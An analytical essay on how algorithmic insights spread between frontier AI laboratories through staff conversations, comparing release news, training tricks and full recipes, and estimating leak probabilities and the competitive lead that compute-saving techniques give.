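A pump designer in Brescia had little use for the cam of a loom, but frontier AI laboratories all train broadly the same type of large language model on thousands of chips. A method that improves one company's model will therefore often improve another's. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for State of AI in 2026*, the machine learning researcher Sebastian Raschka doubts that any company will have a technology no other company can get, because researchers keep changing jobs. He expects budgets and hardware to make the difference. He also says that Kimi, a Chinese model, has the same architecture as DeepSeek's models. Kimi's developers did not need informal contacts to learn that architecture, because DeepSeek describes its models in technical reports.

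Engineering choices transfer less easily than ideas. According to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*, OpenAI worked with the teams that ran the computers to choose the model's shape and training settings. A setting that suits OpenAI's machines may not suit Google, which designs its own chips.

Laboratories that recruit from each other share a vocabulary, so their staff can usually follow a hint. They can also test it, since Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports that AI laboratories spend most of their computing budgets on experiments. It adds that some innovations, such as the transformer (the network design behind most language models), save more as training runs get larger, so they most help companies with a lot of computing power. A small developer might understand the same hint but be unable to check it or gain much from it.

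People may understand a hint without believing it. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic and used to work at OpenAI, gave an example in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. Around 2019 and 2020, his group at OpenAI became convinced that fairly simple algorithms would keep improving if given more computing power and data. The idea can be stated in one sentence, yet he recalls that many people inside and outside the company did not accept it. A researcher who heard it at a party could easily have dismissed it.

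### Better sources

Engineers in Cambridge rated outside contacts low partly because they could answer most questions by asking colleagues or searching the internet. AI researchers can also learn from papers, technical reports and competitors' models. Fast Company Middle East reports an allegation that someone sent Google's Gemini more than 100,000 prompts to work out what makes it so capable.

Buck estimates that the information he would gain by joining a frontier AI company would help him about as much as information from two and a half months in the future, and the company staff he asked gave similar answers. But he was judging how useful the inside information is for making AI go well, and he considers algorithms the least important part of it. A competitor might value the same information much more highly.

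Engineers don't need a friend to learn the standard methods, because good public sources cover them. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that developers increasingly leave algorithmic insights unpublished for commercial reasons, so public sources don't help with those.

As far as Buck knows, relatively little information has been common knowledge across the frontier companies but not public. This counts against the idea that decisive techniques spread freely, because if they regularly passed from one laboratory to the next, there should be a good deal of such information. But Buck works outside all of these companies, so he might not have heard of it.

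### What a friend cannot put into words

The argument that leaks are mostly peripheral starts from the skill needed to train a large model. Weights & Biases describes a rare bug in the GPT-4.5 run involving torch.sum, a standard command for adding numbers. It caused errors without warning, and engineers spent a long time tracking it down. An engineer who worked on it learned how to notice that a run has gone subtly wrong and where to look. She could tell a friend about the bug in a minute, but this would help him only if his company's software had the same fault.

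In an early 2025 Lex Fridman Podcast conversation (*Transcript for DeepSeek, China, OpenAI, NVIDIA, xAI, TSMC, Stargate, and AI Megaclusters*), the speakers agreed that ideas are easy to take from a company but code is hard to take. The analyst Dylan Patel said people discuss ideas a lot, both at house parties in San Francisco and when they change employers. Neither he nor the other guest, the researcher Nathan Lambert, distinguished valuable ideas from ordinary ones.

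OpenAI's experience suggests how much the code matters. Okemwa reports in *Sam Altman says OpenAI is no longer "compute-constrained"* that Alex Paino, who led the machine learning side of GPT-4.5's pretraining, thought five to ten people could now retrain a model as good as GPT-4. He pointed to GPT-4o, which a much smaller team had trained using a lot of what came out of the GPT-4.5 programme. That team could be small because it built on the work of many others. A rival who heard every idea behind GPT-4 would still have had to build the tools.

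In the 2026 conversation, Lambert agreed with Raschka that ideas flow quite freely, but said that human effort and each organisation's culture limit what a laboratory can do with them. On this view, staff could talk a good deal without helping a rival much, because the rival would still be short of the people and time to act on what it heard.

### A few lines of code

The opposing argument is that some of the most valuable knowledge is short. At the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025, Amodei claimed that many algorithmic secrets are "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code". Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Says Spies Are After $100 Million AI Secrets* relays the press coverage.

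Amodei was talking about industrial espionage by China, not conversations between friends, and he was asking the American government to help defend companies like his. He understandably gave no example, and he did not explain the figure. He could have meant what it costs to discover such a secret or what it saves whoever uses it.

Other researchers also think that valuable secrets can be short. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked experts how adversaries might obtain AI techniques, and identified 44 ways. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, their report, describes algorithmic insights as often compact and easy to transfer, and lists casual conversation among the major risks. RAND, the research organisation that published the report, adds that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to convey some of them. These are expert judgements about what could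 happen, not counts of actual leaks.

A published finding shows that such secrets can exist. In 2022 DeepMind reported that developers had been making language models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. It found that the best balance was roughly 20 tokens of text (words or pieces of words) for each of the model's parameters. According to Buck, people at OpenAI and Anthropic already knew this before DeepMind published it, though he doesn't explain how. DeepMind trained more than 400 models to find the rule, but a researcher could have told it to a friend in ten seconds, and the friend's employer could have checked it with a handful of small models.

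A secret worth $100 million is not necessarily decisive, though. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. If a technique saves a share s of the computing power, the time a rival would otherwise need to make up the difference on that trend is:

lead in months = 8 × log₂(1 / (1 − s))

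A technique that saves 10% on a $1 billion training run is worth $100 million, but it gives a lead of only about 1.2 months. Amodei thought costs were falling faster than this estimate assumes, by a factor of about four a year, which would reduce the lead to less than a month. On the slower trend, a technique that saves half the computing power would give a lead of eight months, which most people would call decisive.

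Ten techniques that each save 10% would together cut the computing power needed to about 35% of what it was, which corresponds to a lead of about a year. Techniques often overlap, so the real saving would probably be smaller, but a company that learned ten modest tricks from ten different people could still gain more than one that learned a single famous secret. Breschi and Lissoni's view that small ideas are safe to share is less convincing if a firm's lead consists mostly of small ideas.

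### What rivals learned from o1

Sometimes a rival learns only that an approach works. Okemwa reports that Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, called the mere fact that something is possible "a huge cheat code".

Learning which method worked helps a laboratory much more than learning only that a rival succeeded. Suppose a laboratory has ten promising approaches to a problem, only one of which works, and each takes two months to try. If it tries them in random order, it will need five or six attempts on average, or 11 months. If it hears that a rival has solved the problem but not how, it still expects to need 11 months, but it has good reason not to give up after the third failure. If it hears which approach worked, it needs two months.

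OpenAI's reasoning models come closest to a historical test. A reasoning model works through a problem in a long chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI had a project known as Q* by November 2023 and released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. It disclosed that it had used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, but did not publish the training recipe. About four months later, in January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that many people thought was nearly as good. By March, Amodei was crediting OpenAI with making the first reasoning model and saying that Anthropic had since made its own.

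DeepSeek's four months reflect earlier work and possibly copying as well as the news, so they don't show that the news alone was nearly as useful as the recipe. DeepSeek had published a reinforcement learning method for mathematics in February 2024, well before the news in September, and it showed a preview of its reasoning model that November. OpenAI also claimed to have evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models.

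The ten months before the release are more informative about leaks. Buck has heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed other companies knew about its method. If so, one of the most important techniques of the decade stayed largely inside a San Francisco company for most of a year, in a city where researchers go to the same parties. The story is second-hand, and a rival may have heard about the method without believing it, or may have needed the ten months to make it work. But it is the best available evidence that staff can keep a decisive technique to themselves, at least for a while.

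A leak would have been most valuable during those ten months, because the release then made the news public. Buck thinks competition now pushes companies to release models fairly soon after training, which leaves less time for a leak to matter. He expects this to reverse if one company pulls well ahead and keeps its best models for its own research. Its rivals would then gain more from merely learning that something works, since they could no longer count on reading it in an announcement.

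### Four things an engineer could tell a friend

Suppose an engineer at one frontier laboratory has dinner with a former colleague who now works at another. She knows when her company will release its next model, and that a new way of training models to check their own work has succeeded after a year of failures. She also knows the trick that made it succeed, which is to reward the model for each correct step at first and only for the final answer later. She has worked on most parts of the full training recipe, including the data, the order of the stages, the settings and the code. The trick is a made-up example, and the ratings in the table are judgements, not measurements.

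| What she knows | Ease of telling | Usefulness to the friend's company | Likelihood that she tells |
|---|---|---|---|
| release date | one sentence | low | high |
| news that the method works | one sentence | medium to high | medium |
| specific training technique | a few sentences | high | low |
| full training recipe | impossible in conversation | very high, but much of it fits only her company's systems | close to zero |

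The release date probably comes up first. The engineer's contract may forbid her to mention it, but it will be public within weeks, so telling her friend feels harmless. His company might move up its own launch, but its researchers would learn no new techniques.

She has spent a year on the method, and her pride in it makes it harder to keep quiet. She may also think that she is giving nothing away if she doesn't explain how it works. If her friend's company is already pursuing the same method, the news will only reassure it. If the company gave up on the method six months ago, the news could change its plans for the year. She may not know which is true, so she can't easily judge whether the remark is safe.

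Sometimes people infer what a company will build from whom it hires, without being told. In the early 2025 podcast, the speakers mentioned a researcher who had helped Google's Gemini handle inputs of a million tokens and then moved to Meta. People immediately expected Meta's next model to handle inputs that long too.

The trick is much more valuable than the news, but she will know that it is a secret. She might still tell him if he describes a problem that the trick would solve, or if he once did her a similar favour. His company could test it on a small model within days, without trusting her judgement. Many secrets in other industries take longer to test. A winemaker who hears how a neighbour blends his best wine has to wait for the next vintage to find out whether it works.

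The recipe would be worth the most but is the least likely to come up, because she could not recite it. Her friend's company would have to hire her, and probably several of her colleagues, to get most of it.

The worst risks are therefore in the middle of the table. Most of what she says at dinner will be peripheral, and the most valuable thing she knows is too large to explain there. But the trick itself and the news about the method are both valuable and quick to tell.

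### How small chances add up

A company with a decisive secret needs every conversation to go well. Suppose that staff who know the secret have 1,000 conversations with people at rival laboratories before it becomes public, and that each conversation has a 0.1% chance of passing it on. If the conversations are independent, the chance that at least one of them does is:

1 − (1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

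So the secret will probably get out even if 99.9% of conversations are harmless. The number of conversations and the chance of a leak in each are illustrative, and nobody has measured either. The result also depends heavily on the chance per conversation. If it is 0.01% instead of 0.1%, the chance that the secret gets out falls to about 10%, and if it is 1%, a leak is almost certain.

The weakest assumption is that leaks in different conversations are independent, because discretion varies more between people than between one person's conversations. Suppose 50 people know the secret and each has 20 of the 1,000 conversations. In the table, the average risk stays at 0.1% per conversation but is concentrated in fewer and fewer people.

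| Who might tell | Chance of at least one leak |
|---|---|
| everyone, in 0.1% of conversations | 63% |
| one person in 50, in 5% of conversations | 48% |
| one person in 500, in half of all conversations | 10% |

The expected number of leaks is one in every row. In the last row, the company usually employs nobody who leaks, but if it does employ such a person, that person tells about ten people. Buck's impression that most of his contacts are careful and a few volunteer secrets suggests that the risk varies from person to person. If so, 63% is probably too high for a secret with an average risk of 0.1%, though it is much too low for a company that has hired one of the talkative few.

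A leak also has to reach someone who understands it, believes it and can persuade colleagues to try it. If only one leak in five meets these conditions, the 63% falls to 18%. But the calculation ignores second-hand talk. The friend who hears the trick at dinner may tell friends at a third company, and he has less reason than the engineer to be careful with it.

The company can lower the chance of a leak by letting fewer people know the secret. If half as many people with the same habits knew it, there would be 500 conversations instead of 1,000, and the chance of a leak would fall from 63% to 39%. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this kind of compartmentalisation the central principle for protecting insights. Their strictest levels of security also restrict researchers' travel and communication, and they warn that measures at those levels would probably reshape how a company works.

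SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that OpenAI's tighter controls on information made it harder for teams to work together, and quotes one person who recalled that "you either had everything or nothing". Over time, the company gave more people access to the specific information they needed. Buck estimates that an ordinary technical employee at a frontier company still closes more than half of the information gap between a well-connected outsider and the chief executive. If he is right, many people could give away something important.
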